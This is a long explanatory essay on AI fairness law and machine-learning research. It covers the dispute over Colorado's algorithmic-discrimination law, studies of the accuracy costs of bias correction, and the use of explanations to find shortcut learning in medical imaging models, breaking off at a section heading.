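President Trump criticized Colorado's 2024 law in an executive order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote that its ban on algorithmic discrimination "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid a differential impact on protected groups. He directed the Commerce Department to list state laws that require models to "alter their truthful outputs", and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to explain when federal law overrides them.

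The order does not spell out its reasoning, but it presumably starts from the fact that groups sometimes differ in what a model predicts, such as the share who repay a loan. An accurate model will reproduce that difference. On this reasoning, if the law holds a company responsible for the difference, the company will change the outputs until it disappears, and some of the changed outputs will be wrong.

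The Justice Department (2026) repeated the charge about false results when it moved to join xAI's suit in April. It also argued that the law was unconstitutional because it made companies prevent unintentional differences between races and sexes but exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity. According to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk’s xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026), the department said in its court filing that the law distorted models' outputs.

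On 1 July the FTC proposed a policy under which companies that train chatbots to avoid discriminatory answers may be deceiving consumers (Rozen and Godoy, 2026, *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*). The proposal singled out Colorado's 2024 law, although the state had already repealed it (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

The law's defenders can point out that the statute prohibited only *unlawful* differential treatment or impact, and that the executive order omits the word "unlawful" when it quotes the statute. Other laws determine what is unlawful, and they do not generally require equal results. Federal employment law lets an employer keep a selection method with unequal results if the method is job-related and consistent with business necessity. It also forbids employers to use different cut-off scores by race or sex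 in employment tests, so the most direct way to equalize results in hiring is illegal. The statute's exemption for efforts to increase diversity permitted them but did not require them. Manny for Colorado's *Colorado Passes First-in-the-Nation Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Law* (2024), a sponsor's press release, described the law as setting "reasonable standards for transparency and accountability in AI".

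The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, opposed the FTC's proposal on different grounds. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) wrote, "The government may not install itself as the arbiter of truth." This argument concerns who should judge a model's outputs and does not address whether bias corrections make them less accurate.

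The defenders have the better case about what the statute required, but the critics' worry about what companies might have done is harder to dismiss. A company cannot know in advance which gaps a court will call unlawful, so removing every gap may look like an easy way to limit its legal risk. Lawyers and researchers often use the "four-fifths rule" from US employment guidelines, under which a selection rate below 80% of the most-favoured group's counts as evidence of harm. A cautious compliance officer could easily turn that rule of thumb into a target.

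### Measuring a gap, repairing a cause and forcing equality

People in this dispute often conflate measuring a gap between groups, repairing a cause of error, and forcing equal outcomes. Measuring a gap doesn't change a model's outputs, so it can't make them false. Repairing a cause of error, such as missing data, changes outputs by giving the model more information, while forcing equal outcomes changes them without adding any information about the people concerned. The objection that bias correction makes results false applies only to forcing equal outcomes. The 2024 law required companies to measure gaps, and its duty to "mitigate" risks could have led them either to repair causes or to force equal outcomes.

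A hypothetical lender illustrates the difference. It has 1,000 applicants in each of two groups, and 80% of group A and 60% of group B would repay if approved. Its current model has little information about group B because many of its members rent their homes and the lender has no record of their rent payments. The lender then buys that data. The last two rows of the table show two ways of forcing the approval rates together afterwards.

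| Version | Approved, A | Approved, B | Correct decisions, A | Correct decisions, B | Correct decisions, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 800 | 400 | 92% | 68% | 80% |
| With rent data | 800 | 580 | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Both groups set to 69% | 690 | 690 | at most 89% | at most 91% | at most 90% |
| Group A lowered to B's rate | 580 | 580 | at most 78% | 92% | at most 85% |

The rent data improves accuracy and nearly halves the gap in approvals, from 40 to 22 percentage points. The remaining gap is almost the same size as the real difference in repayment. Among good borrowers there is hardly any gap left, because the model now approves 95% of those in group A and 92% of those in group B, where it previously approved 57%.

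As in the invented clinic, requiring equal approval rates then limits accuracy. With both rates set to 69%, the lender refuses at least 110 good borrowers in group A and makes at least 90 bad loans in group B. By the limit that Parikh and colleagues used, at least 10% of its decisions, half the 20-point difference in repayment, must be wrong at any equal rate. Equal approval rates must therefore lower the accuracy of any model that is right more than 90% of the time. The current model is right 80% of the time, so equal rates would not necessarily make it less accurate. They might improve it, because it refuses so many good borrowers in group B. The federal objection thus becomes stronger as models improve. If the base rates are equal, the limit does not require any loss of accuracy.

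A lender doesn't know the true base rates. It sees whether approved borrowers repay, but never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. A model's "truthful outputs" may therefore be based on records that lack the cases in dispute.

### How often correction costs accuracy

*A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 17 bias correction methods on eight prediction tasks drawn from public data sets. The methods changed the training data, the training process or the finished model's decisions. The study used 11 measures of performance and four of fairness, and counted only statistically significant changes.

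The bias corrections reduced performance in 53% of the cases studied and improved fairness in 46%. Both performance and fairness got worse in 25% of cases. Even the most successful method was best in only 30%.

The 53% figure supports the federal worry that bias corrections often reduce accuracy. It measures how often performance fell, not by how much, and a statistically significant drop can be tiny. The 25% of cases in which both performance and fairness fell are stronger evidence against the methods, because people can reasonably disagree about giving up some accuracy for fairness, but nobody would choose to lose both.

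Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2021) found a more encouraging result in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness–accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*. They studied programmes with limited places in education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety. A model ranks people or buildings by need, and the programme takes as many from the top as it can handle. The researchers set a separate cut-off for each group so that the programme would reach the same share of those actually in need in every group while filling the same number of places. Fairness improved substantially with almost no loss of accuracy across different programme sizes and time periods.

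One likely reason is that the adjustment swaps people close to the cut-off, whose predicted needs are nearly the same. Another is that the measure requires reaching an equal share of the people in need in each group. A group with more need can therefore receive more places, so the correction doesn't have to offset differences in base rates. In the lender example, the gap that Rodolfa and colleagues closed corresponds to the one that rent data almost removed, not the 22-point gap in approvals.

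The two studies are compatible. Chen and colleagues applied general-purpose methods across standard benchmarks, while Rodolfa and colleagues chose a fairness goal to suit each programme and adjusted the model for it. Together they suggest that a company can often correct bias with little loss of accuracy if it chooses the right fairness measure, and that using a method from a software library without testing it is risky.

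### Closing a gap by serving one group worse

The last row of the lender's table shows levelling down. The lender closes the gap by refusing at least 220 good borrowers in group A, and nobody in group B gains. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that this is a common result of fairness methods, because most of them minimise a difference between groups, and making the better-served group worse off also reduces that difference. Philosophers have long objected to strict equality on the grounds that it is odd to call a change fairer if it harms some people and helps none. In medicine, levelling down would mean missing more cancers in one group so that the miss rates match.

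In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) report that existing fairness methods for image classifiers narrowed gaps between groups by making predictions worse for all of them, with the largest losses in the groups the model had been most accurate for. Many methods hurt even the most disadvantaged group. The researchers argue that large networks already fit their training data almost perfectly for every group, so the gap appears only on new images and a penalty based on training errors has little left to correct. Their own method, which created additional training examples for the groups with the worst results, was the only one they tested that improved results for those groups.

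This supports repair over forced equality, but it also shows a weakness in any rule based only on gaps between groups. A company that reports a gap of zero could have reached it by helping one group or by harming the other. Publishing each group's error rate before and after the correction would show which happened, with almost no extra work.

### Eight tests of threshold correction

A deployer that buys a model usually can't retrain it, but it can change the score threshold it uses to make decisions. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested the most accessible tool for this, ThresholdOptimizer, from the free software library Fairlearn. ThresholdOptimizer keeps the model's scores and sets a separate threshold for each group so that selection rates are equal on the data used to choose the thresholds.

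The study covered eight evaluations from seven independent data sources, in areas including criminal justice, income, bar exams, lending, health care and school grades. It used three types of model: logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs; random forest, which averages many decision trees; and gradient boosting, which builds trees in sequence to correct earlier errors. The main measure was the gap between the highest and lowest selection rates among groups.

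The correction narrowed the gap in nine of 14 combinations of model and data that started with a gap above 20 percentage points. It widened the gap in three of the four that started with a gap below 5 points. The 14 include two analyses of the same law-school data. Keeping only one of them changes the count to six of 11 or seven of 12, depending on which is kept.

Narla found that in four of the five failures, groups with fewer than 30 people in the test data determined the measured gap. The fifth failure came from choosing thresholds on the same records used to train the model. The table gives the gaps in percentage points.

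| Data and model | Original result | After the check | What the check changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 54.5 to 71.4 | 38.5 to 18.7 | Left out groups under 30 |
| COMPAS, random forest | 56.8 to 71.4 | 20.2 to 16.3 | Left out groups under 30 |
| US incomes, logistic regression | 30.1 to 34.8 | 30.1 to 11.4 | Left out groups under 30 |
| US incomes, gradient boosting | 30.2 to 37.3 | 30.2 to 7.8 | Left out groups under 30 |
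| Student grades, random forest | 23.5 to 36.3 | 23.5 to 0.7 | Chose thresholds on unseen records |

The COMPAS test set on reoffending included 1,235 defendants, of whom seven were Asian and one was Native American. A group of one has a selection rate of either 0% or 100%, and in a group of seven, each prediction moves the rate by about 14 points. After bias correction, the gap in selection rates was 71.4 points, or five-sevenths, which suggests that predictions about these eight people determined the result.

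Leaving out groups of fewer than 30 people makes the results steadier but still not precise. For a group of 30 with a selection rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error is about plus or minus 18 points. Leaving out the smallest groups also means the audit no longer checks whether the system works for them. A developer who wants to check this has to collect more data on those groups.

The three gaps that widened in nearly fair models all stayed well under the 10 points that researchers commonly accept. One grew from 1.8 to 1.9 points. The other two came from a single set of agricultural loans, where the groups were types of business such as partnerships and corporations, and the larger increase was from 0.9 to 3.1 points. A gap that starts near zero also has little room to fall, so random variation alone will tend to widen it. These results suggest that correcting a model that barely needs it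 brings little benefit and some risk.

The effect of bias correction on accuracy varied widely. In one version of the law-school evaluation, the gaps shrank by 96% to 97% for all three models, but accuracy fell by 14.8 points for logistic regression, 15.9 for gradient boosting and only 1.0 for random forest. On the COMPAS and income data, no model lost more than 3.5 points, and one gained slightly.

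### A corrected model that flagged everyone more

The consumer loans from Lending Club, an online lender, show that a closed gap can be misleading. Before the correction, the gradient-boosting model predicted default for the poorest quarter of borrowers 2.8 times as often as for the richest quarter. Afterwards, the ratio was 0.97. Narla found that the model now predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every income group, up from under 4% of borrowers overall, rather than being more lenient with poorer borrowers. The true default rate was 20%.

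At least half of those new predictions of default must be wrong. These errors fit the executive order's concern about false results, but the fairness requirement may not have caused them, because the correction tool also changed how default was predicted. The original model predicted default only when the risk passed the software's standard threshold, and few loans are that risky. The tool instead maximised balanced accuracy, which averages the share of defaulters caught and the share of good borrowers cleared. With one defaulter for every four good borrowers, missing one defaulter counts as much as wrongly flagging four good borrowers. That goal alone could have multiplied the predictions of default. The study did not run the version that would separate the two causes.

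The uncorrected model was also inaccurate. It predicted default for under 4% of borrowers when 20% defaulted, so it was wrong about at least 16% of all borrowers. It flagged the poorest quarter 2.8 times as often as the richest, although their actual default rate was only 1.44 times as high. A strict threshold can exaggerate a moderate difference in risk this way even when the scores are unbiased. The corrected decisions erased the difference between income groups, but a law that protected the model's original output as truthful would have protected decisions that overstated it.

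### When fairness fails to carry over to new data

The random forest memorised the student-grade records it was trained on, reaching 100% accuracy on them. Its scores for those students were therefore far more confident than its scores for new ones, and thresholds that equalised the groups in training did not equalise them in the test. Holding back a quarter of the training records from the model and choosing the thresholds on those records fixed this. Logistic regression and gradient boosting had memorised less of their data, and for them this method produced smaller improvements than choosing the thresholds on all the training records.

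Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025) study the general problem in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*. Ordinary overfitting means that a model is more accurate on its training data than on new data. Fairness overfitting is the same thing for a gap between groups:

fairness generalisation error = gap on new data − gap on training data

The researchers derived upper limits on this error from how much information the trained model retains about the particular records it learned from. The more a model would have changed if trained on different records, the more it can overfit, and so look fair in training but be unfair in use. The limits assume that new data come from the same source as the training data, so they don't apply when a model moves to another hospital.

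Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, studied what happens when the source of the data changes slightly. Their tool infers a causal graph, a diagram of which characteristics influence which, from a data set. The data alone often can't show which way an influence runs. In US census data, for example, sex may influence occupation, or the link may run the other way because people see certain occupations as male or female. The tool generates an artificial data set from each of two versions of the graph, applies the same fairness practice to both and compares the results. If they differ by more than a set amount, the tool has found a failure. Otherwise it alters the graph slightly and tries again.

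The researchers tested eight practices on six prediction tasks. ThresholdOptimizer and another standard method, Calibrated Equalized Odds, which is designed to reduce error gaps while keeping probabilities accurate, were not robust in most cases. Advice about which inputs to use was not robust either, because it depended on the version of the census graph. Under one version, leaving out certain inputs widened the gap between men and women in how often the model recognised high earners by up to 15 points, while under the other, leaving out inputs always narrowed it.

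Because the tool searches for failures, its results show that failures exist close to realistic data, but not how often a company would encounter them. The test looks for stability, so a consistently harmful practice can also pass. Even so, the study adds a reason for caution, because a correction that works on one set of records may depend on social patterns that differ in the next city or change within a few years. Larger test groups and held-back data can't remove that risk.

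### Resistance to deliberate attack

In security, robustness also means resistance to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model, such as an image with changes too small for a person to notice. The usual defence, adversarial training, adds such examples to the training data. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) found that this defence protects some kinds of image better than others. The defended model recognised 93% of ordinary car pictures and 67% of attacked ones, compared with 65% and 17% for cats.

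A shortage of cat pictures can't explain the disparity, because the training set had equal numbers of each class and the researchers did not find it in models trained without the defence. The experiment shows that a measure meant to make a model more dependable can create a gap that an average conceals. It does not show that fairness corrections weaken security, and cars and cats are not social groups. A security team that breaks its results down by group, as a fairness tester would, can see which cases remain vulnerable despite the defence.

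## Finding faults in pneumonia and COVID-19 models with explanations

Comparing error rates between groups shows which people a model fails, but not which inputs cause the errors. Developers hope explanations will identify those inputs. In a well-known example from the mid-1990s, a large project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one data set, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But another system in the project, which produced readable rules, had learned a rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients.

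Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explain that the rule was true of the data. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate to below average. If a hospital used this pattern to send them home, they would lose the care that had kept their death rate low. As with the hospital score that predicted costs, the label didn't match the decision, because it recorded deaths under the treatment patients received, while the hospital needed to know what would happen without that treatment.

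The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to remove it, such as leaving asthma out of the inputs, but they couldn't see what else the networks had learned. For example, if pregnant women also received extra care, the networks might rate them as low-risk too. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression, although its measured accuracy was lower. The readable rules had led them not to use the networks on patients, but had not fixed the networks' faults.

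### A model that doctors can edit

Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's data sets, with 14,199 patients, and trained a generalised additive model (GAM). This type of model learns a separate curve for each input and adds up the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Here p is the predicted probability of death, β₀ is a baseline, and each f is a curve, such as risk by age. An extended version, GA2M, adds terms for selected pairs of inputs, such as age and cancer. The prediction uses only these terms, so a doctor can view each one on a graph and change it without retraining the model.

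The table shows an invented patient with asthma. The baseline of −2.2 corresponds to a risk of about 10%.

| Asthma term | Baseline | Age | High fever | Asthma | Total | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As learned | −2.2 | +0.35 | +1.0 | −0.4 | −1.25 | 22% |
| Removed | −2.2 | +0.35 | +1.0 | 0 | −0.85 | 30% |
| Redrawn by a doctor | −2.2 | +0.35 | +1.0 | +0.4 | −0.45 | 39% |

The graphs also showed problems that the 1990s project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk of death, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. The heart rate curve had an odd shape because the data listed a heart rate of zero for 91% of patients, the code for "normal or not measured". This is good evidence that a readable model can help people find faults in data as well as in predictions.

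It is harder to show that the edit makes the model more reliable. Asthma patients in the test data also received intensive care and died less often, so correcting the asthma term would probably lower the model's score on that test. A fair test would need data on asthma patients who were treated less aggressively, and withholding care to get it would usually be unethical. The case for the edit is strong, but it is based on medical knowledge, and nobody has measured the gain in reliability.

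### COVID-19 detectors that failed in new hospitals

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported that their models could detect the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, doubted these claims because of how the teams had assembled their data. The X-rays of COVID-19 patients came from one source and the rest came from another, so a model could use any difference between the sources to tell the two groups apart.

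The researchers trained their own models the same way, using 112,120 images without COVID-19 from a single American hospital and 408 images with it from scientific publications and websites. The models had an AUROC of 0.992 on new images from these sources, but only 0.76 on images from the Valencia region of Spain. Guessing would give 0.5, so the models lost about half of their advantage over guessing. Models trained on the Spanish images did no better on images from elsewhere. Their AUROC fell from 0.995 to 0.70, even though all of the Spanish images came from one region.

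An external test was enough to reveal this failure. Further tests ruled out some other causes, since the same problem appeared in simpler models and in models whose positive cases included only patients in whom a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19. The researchers then used explanations to identify which features the models relied on.

### How software makes a saliency map

A saliency map is a heat map of the pixels that influenced a prediction. The simplest kind takes three steps:

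1. Run the X-ray through the network and record its score for COVID-19.
2. For each pixel, calculate the gradient, which is how much the score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter.
3. Ignore whether the change is up or down, and colour each pixel by its size.

This can miss an important feature. Once a text marker has pushed the score close to its maximum, brightening the marker a little more changes almost nothing, although the marker decided the result. A method called Integrated Gradients deals with this by starting from a baseline image, such as a black one, and blending it gradually into the real X-ray. The score for pixel i is:

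attribution = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average gradient for pixel i on the way from b to x

Here x is the X-ray and b is the baseline. DeGrave and colleagues used Expected Gradients, a variant that averages the result over many baselines. Their baselines were X-rays of patients without COVID-19.

SHAP, a popular method for both images and tables, approximates a different score, the Shapley value. Suppose a model gives a risk of 10% when an X-ray has neither a lung shadow nor a certain marker, 30% with only the shadow, 50% with only the marker and 90% with both. The shadow raises the risk by 20 percentage points if added first and 40 if added second, so its score is the average, 30. The marker raises it by 40 or 60, so its score is 50. The two scores add up to the full rise of 80 points. LIME, another common method, fits a simple model to the complex model's predictions for slightly altered versions of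 one input and uses the simple model's weights as the explanation.

### What the explanations added

DeGrave and colleagues' maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted the letters marking the patient's left or right side, arrows drawn on the image, the image's edges, and the diaphragm. DeGrave and colleagues also trained generative networks to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. These networks changed the lungs in the images, but they frequently changed the markers and edges too.

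The researchers then tested the markers by swapping them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The negative image's predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. The positive image's fell only slightly, to about 99%, although this was also a large shift on the model's internal scale. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None shifted the positive image's score more than the marker had, and only four shifted the negative image's score more. Swapping the markers gives stronger evidence than a heat map because it shows how the prediction changes when the marker does, but the researchers had used the heat maps to find where to look.

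Explanations can also reveal shortcuts that an external test misses. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam (front to back or back to front) even in images from new hospitals. If COVID-19 is more common among men at both the training hospitals and the new ones, a model that recognises men will pass the external test partly for the wrong reason. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that genuine signs of disease account for only a minority of their models' performance. That is plausible, but they didn't measure how much of the remaining performance came from such shortcuts.

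The practical harm was probably small. In an article about the study, the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) quoted DeGrave as saying that clinical use of these models was "rare or nonexistent".

Researchers can detect some shortcuts in the data before training a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that each respond to one irrelevant property, such as sharpness. If such a classifier can separate COVID-19 patients from the others, the data contain that shortcut. The classifiers detected sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a popular data set assembled by computer scientists, but neither in three data sets curated by medical professionals. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* presents a free tool that checks X-ray collections and suggests images for a person to review.

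### Tests with planted faults

Nobody knows for certain what a correct explanation of a real model would look like, so Julius Adebayo of MIT and colleagues created faults themselves and checked whether explanations revealed them.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed a minimal requirement. If researchers replace a network's learned weights with random numbers, its saliency maps should change, because the network has lost what it learned. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), the maps from two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, did not depend on what the model had learned. Such a map can show a convincing outline of a dog without revealing how the model recognises dogs. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes part of this, finding that the result depends on the images used and that Guided Backpropagation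 passes a modified test on images with several objects. A failed check is therefore a reason to be cautious with a method, but it doesn't prove that the method never works.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a network to distinguish birds from dogs after placing every bird against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network learned the backgrounds so well that it could sort pictures of empty sky and empty forest with 97% accuracy. The saliency maps highlighted the backgrounds, but they failed to reveal mislabeled training pictures. When the researchers gave 10% of the training pictures the wrong label, the maps for those pictures looked much the same as the maps from a model trained on the correct labels.

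The study also asked 54 people to decide whether to recommend models for sale. Most of those who saw maps of the background model noticed that the highlighting was not where they expected, yet some still recommended that model. People rejected the model with wrong labels more firmly, but mainly because they saw that its predictions were wrong.

### Why unsuspected shortcuts are harder to find

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations reveal a model's faults when users don't know what to look for. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class of images in three data sets (hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog breeds). They counted a model as faulty if adding the same feature to other images switched more than 85% of its predictions to that class.

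The maps highlighted the tag in tagged images but had trouble revealing the blur, even in blurred images. The maps also tended to highlight the tag for models that ignored it, so a developer who trusted them would raise false alarms.

Without tagged images, the evidence is less clear than the paper's title suggests. For most methods, the maps of faulty and sound models were only weakly similar on the paper's own scale, so the fault did change the maps. But a developer usually has no sound copy of the model for comparison, and a changed map of an untagged image doesn't point to a tag. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a common measure for comparing explanation methods in this situation and concludes more optimistically that some of them may work.

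The researchers also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants received a warning about possible shortcuts. The table shows the median ratings of the faulty model.

| What participants saw | Without a warning | With a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency maps | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 3 | 2 |
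| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people more hesitant, which has some value, but only those who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the model. TCAV, the method behind the concept scores, measures how much a prediction depends on a feature that the user names, so someone has to think of the tag before TCAV can test for it.

A developer can also miss the tags by chance. If 2% of X-rays carry a tag, a developer who inspects 20 maps has a 33% chance of seeing at least one tagged image, and one who inspects 100 has an 87% chance. The developer must also realise that the tag is irrelevant, which may take a radiologist. In the Allen School's article, Janizek warned that a model may seem to behave well on a few X-rays and that problems become clear only after looking at many.

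A developer who already suspects the tag can test for its effect without a heat map, by adding it to some images and counting how many predictions change. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a similar check for text classifiers, which also needs no heat map. It uses real examples that contain a suspicious word but whose correct label is the opposite of what the word suggests. If the word "masterpiece" usually appears in positive film reviews, the check uses negative reviews that contain it. A model that relies on the word will misclassify these as positive more often than other negative reviews.

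Software may also be able to suggest possible shortcuts. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) presents a system that looks for recurring sounds in a model's explanations and describes them in words. The researchers planted five misleading sounds in training data, and the models learned four of them as shortcuts. The system described three of these clearly and the fourth, wind, only as a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms. The approach is promising because nobody had to name the shortcuts in advance, but four cases are too few to estimate how often the system would miss one.

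### How practitioners do

In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) gave 18 machine-learning practitioners a faulty model for recognising ten species of bird. The model identified one woodpecker by the cactus it sat on and one duck by the water around it. Each participant spent an hour with an interface that combined heat maps, written summaries of the features the model used, and error counts.

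Two-thirds of the practitioners succeeded. Participants found an average of 3.5 faults with suitable corrections, and the best of the experienced participants found seven. They often made specific proposals, such as treating male and female pine grosbeaks as separate classes because the males are red and the females yellow.

Participants mostly overlooked faults behind correct predictions until the researchers prompted them. They usually began by looking at mistakes, but a model that recognises water instead of ducks makes no visible mistakes if every picture of a duck contains water. Some also drew a wrong conclusion from a few images and didn't check it against others. Nobody carried out the corrections. The study also had no comparison group without explanations, so it doesn't show how many faults the explanations helped people find.

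Weber (2025), in *Explainability for Embedding AI*, found much lower success than the bird study. In a survey, 21 people, mostly computer science students, used SHAP and LIME to examine a model of Californian house prices. Weber had corrupted the income figures for some expensive areas and swapped the names of two inputs. Two participants found one of the faults with SHAP, and one participant found a fault with LIME. Yet participants generally felt they understood the model and had confidence in it. Their lower level of experience and the simpler interface probably explain part of the difference between the studies.

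Many developers don't use these tools. In *Faulty or Ready?*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 practitioners about how they decide whether an image model is ready for use. Most of them didn't know the research on debugging such models.

### From finding to repair

For images, the closest equivalent to editing the asthma term is removing a concept from a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts readable concepts, such as "yellow wing", and uses only those to choose a label. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), a user marks concepts as irrelevant, and the developer removes them and retrains the model. Six computer science students did the marking in the study's user sessions. They could probably tell that a forest is not part of a bird, but marking concepts for X-rays would need a specialist.

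Developers can also penalise a shortcut during training. As *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) explains, someone marks the irrelevant parts of the training images, and training then minimises a combined loss:

prediction error + λ × attribution to the irrelevant parts

A larger λ pushes the model harder to ignore those parts. However, the penalty acts on the explanation, so if the attribution method is unfaithful, training might clean up the heat map while the model still relies on the shortcut.

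Researchers can check whether a repair worked by breaking the link between the shortcut and the label in the test data. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) does this with pictures of clothing, in which a coloured patch, a background or a tint matches the clothing type in up to 95% of training images. One test set keeps this pattern, and another assigns the patch, background or tint at random. A repaired model that does well only on the first set still depends on the shortcut, even if its explanation maps look sensible.

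*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared three repairs based on explanations with two that don't use explanations: GroupDRO, which also appeared in the X-ray experiments, and a method that retrains only a network's last layer on a small balanced set. The comparison was deliberately hard, with little data and very strong shortcuts. The explanation-based repairs generally worked better on cases where the shortcut no longer held.

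The most consistent method was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which changes an image just enough to flip the model's answer and adds the altered image to the training data. For instance, if changing only a marker on an X-ray flips the diagnosis, training on the altered X-ray with its true label teaches the model to ignore the marker.

This is the best evidence here that explanations can lead to more robust models, though there are reasons to expect smaller gains elsewhere. Bender also led the work that introduced the method that performed best. The study applied GroupDRO to models that had already learned the shortcut, whereas developers normally use it from the start of training. Earlier benchmarks of other repairs had mixed results, and in some of them ordinary training worked just as well.

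Delzer and Bender also found that all the methods except the best-performing one need labels showing which images contain the shortcut. Software that sorts heat maps into clusters can supply these labels, but it worked poorly for complex features and very rare groups. Choosing a method's settings was also unreliable, because the validation data contained so few images without the usual link between shortcut and label. A hospital with little data may therefore know about a shortcut and still be unable to tell whether a repair has worked.

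*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) notes that some repairs work on a model that has already been trained, which helps when the full training data are unavailable, as they usually are to a hospital that buys a model.

### Interpretability and accuracy

If readable models were as accurate as complex ones, developers could avoid many of these problems by using them from the start. Caruana and colleagues found that readable models lost hardly any accuracy on tabular patient data. Their second task was to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 3,956 inputs and training data from 195,901 patients. The table shows the models' AUROCs.

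| Model | Readable | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| GAM | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA2M | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The 1990s neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same pneumonia data, which would put them roughly level with GA2M. So the project had to choose between accuracy and safety largely because of the methods available at the time. The comparison covers only two tasks, and the additive method's own developers ran it. The readmission model is also hard to read in full because it has 4,456 terms. A doctor can see which terms mattered most for one patient, but nobody is likely to check them all for another rule like the asthma one.

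Images are harder because, as DeGrave and colleagues point out, a pixel has no consistent meaning across X-rays. A curve for a single pixel would not help a doctor, so designers of readable image models use concepts or larger patches. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents a patch-based classifier whose maps changed greatly when the researchers randomised its weights. This suggests that the maps reflect what the model has learned, but it doesn't show whether such models can be as accurate as ordinary ones.

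Simplicity alone doesn't help either, since DeGrave and colleagues' simpler models failed in new hospitals too.

The usual comparison, on images from the same sources as the training data, can also overstate how much accuracy a readable model loses. Suppose a readable COVID-19 detector ignored the markers and had an AUROC of 0.85 everywhere. It would score far below DeGrave and colleagues' network on images from the original sources, where the network scored 0.992, but clearly above it in Valencia, where the network scored 0.76.

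## Whether explanations help clinicians catch AI errors

A developer examines a model to find its general faults, while a doctor using it has to judge whether its prediction is right for one patient. The patient depends on how reliable the doctor and the AI are together, because the doctor can lose the benefit of an accurate model by ignoring it, or prevent a poor one from doing harm by rejecting all its mistakes.

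| | AI advice is right | AI advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor accepts it | Appropriate | Over-reliance |
| Doctor rejects it | Under-reliance | Appropriate |

Suppose a doctor answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 70 right, while an AI gets 80 right. Both are right on 60 questions and both are wrong on 10. They disagree on the other 30, where the AI is right 20 times and the doctor 10 times.

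| How the doctor handles disagreements | Correct advice accepted (of 20) | Wrong advice rejected (of 10) | Final answers right (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the AI | 0 | 10 | 70 |
| Follows it half the time, at random | 10 | 5 | 75 |
| Follows it 80% of the time, at random | 16 | 2 | 78 |
| Always follows it | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Accepts 80% of correct advice and rejects 80% of wrong advice | 16 | 8 | 84 |

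If an explanation only made the doctor more trusting, so that they followed the AI 80% of the time instead of 50%, the number of correct answers would rise from 75 to 78. But the doctor would catch two of the AI's errors instead of five. A rise in average accuracy therefore doesn't show that explanations help people catch errors. Researchers have to report results separately for cases where the AI's advice was right and cases where it was wrong.

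### A trial with deliberately biased AI

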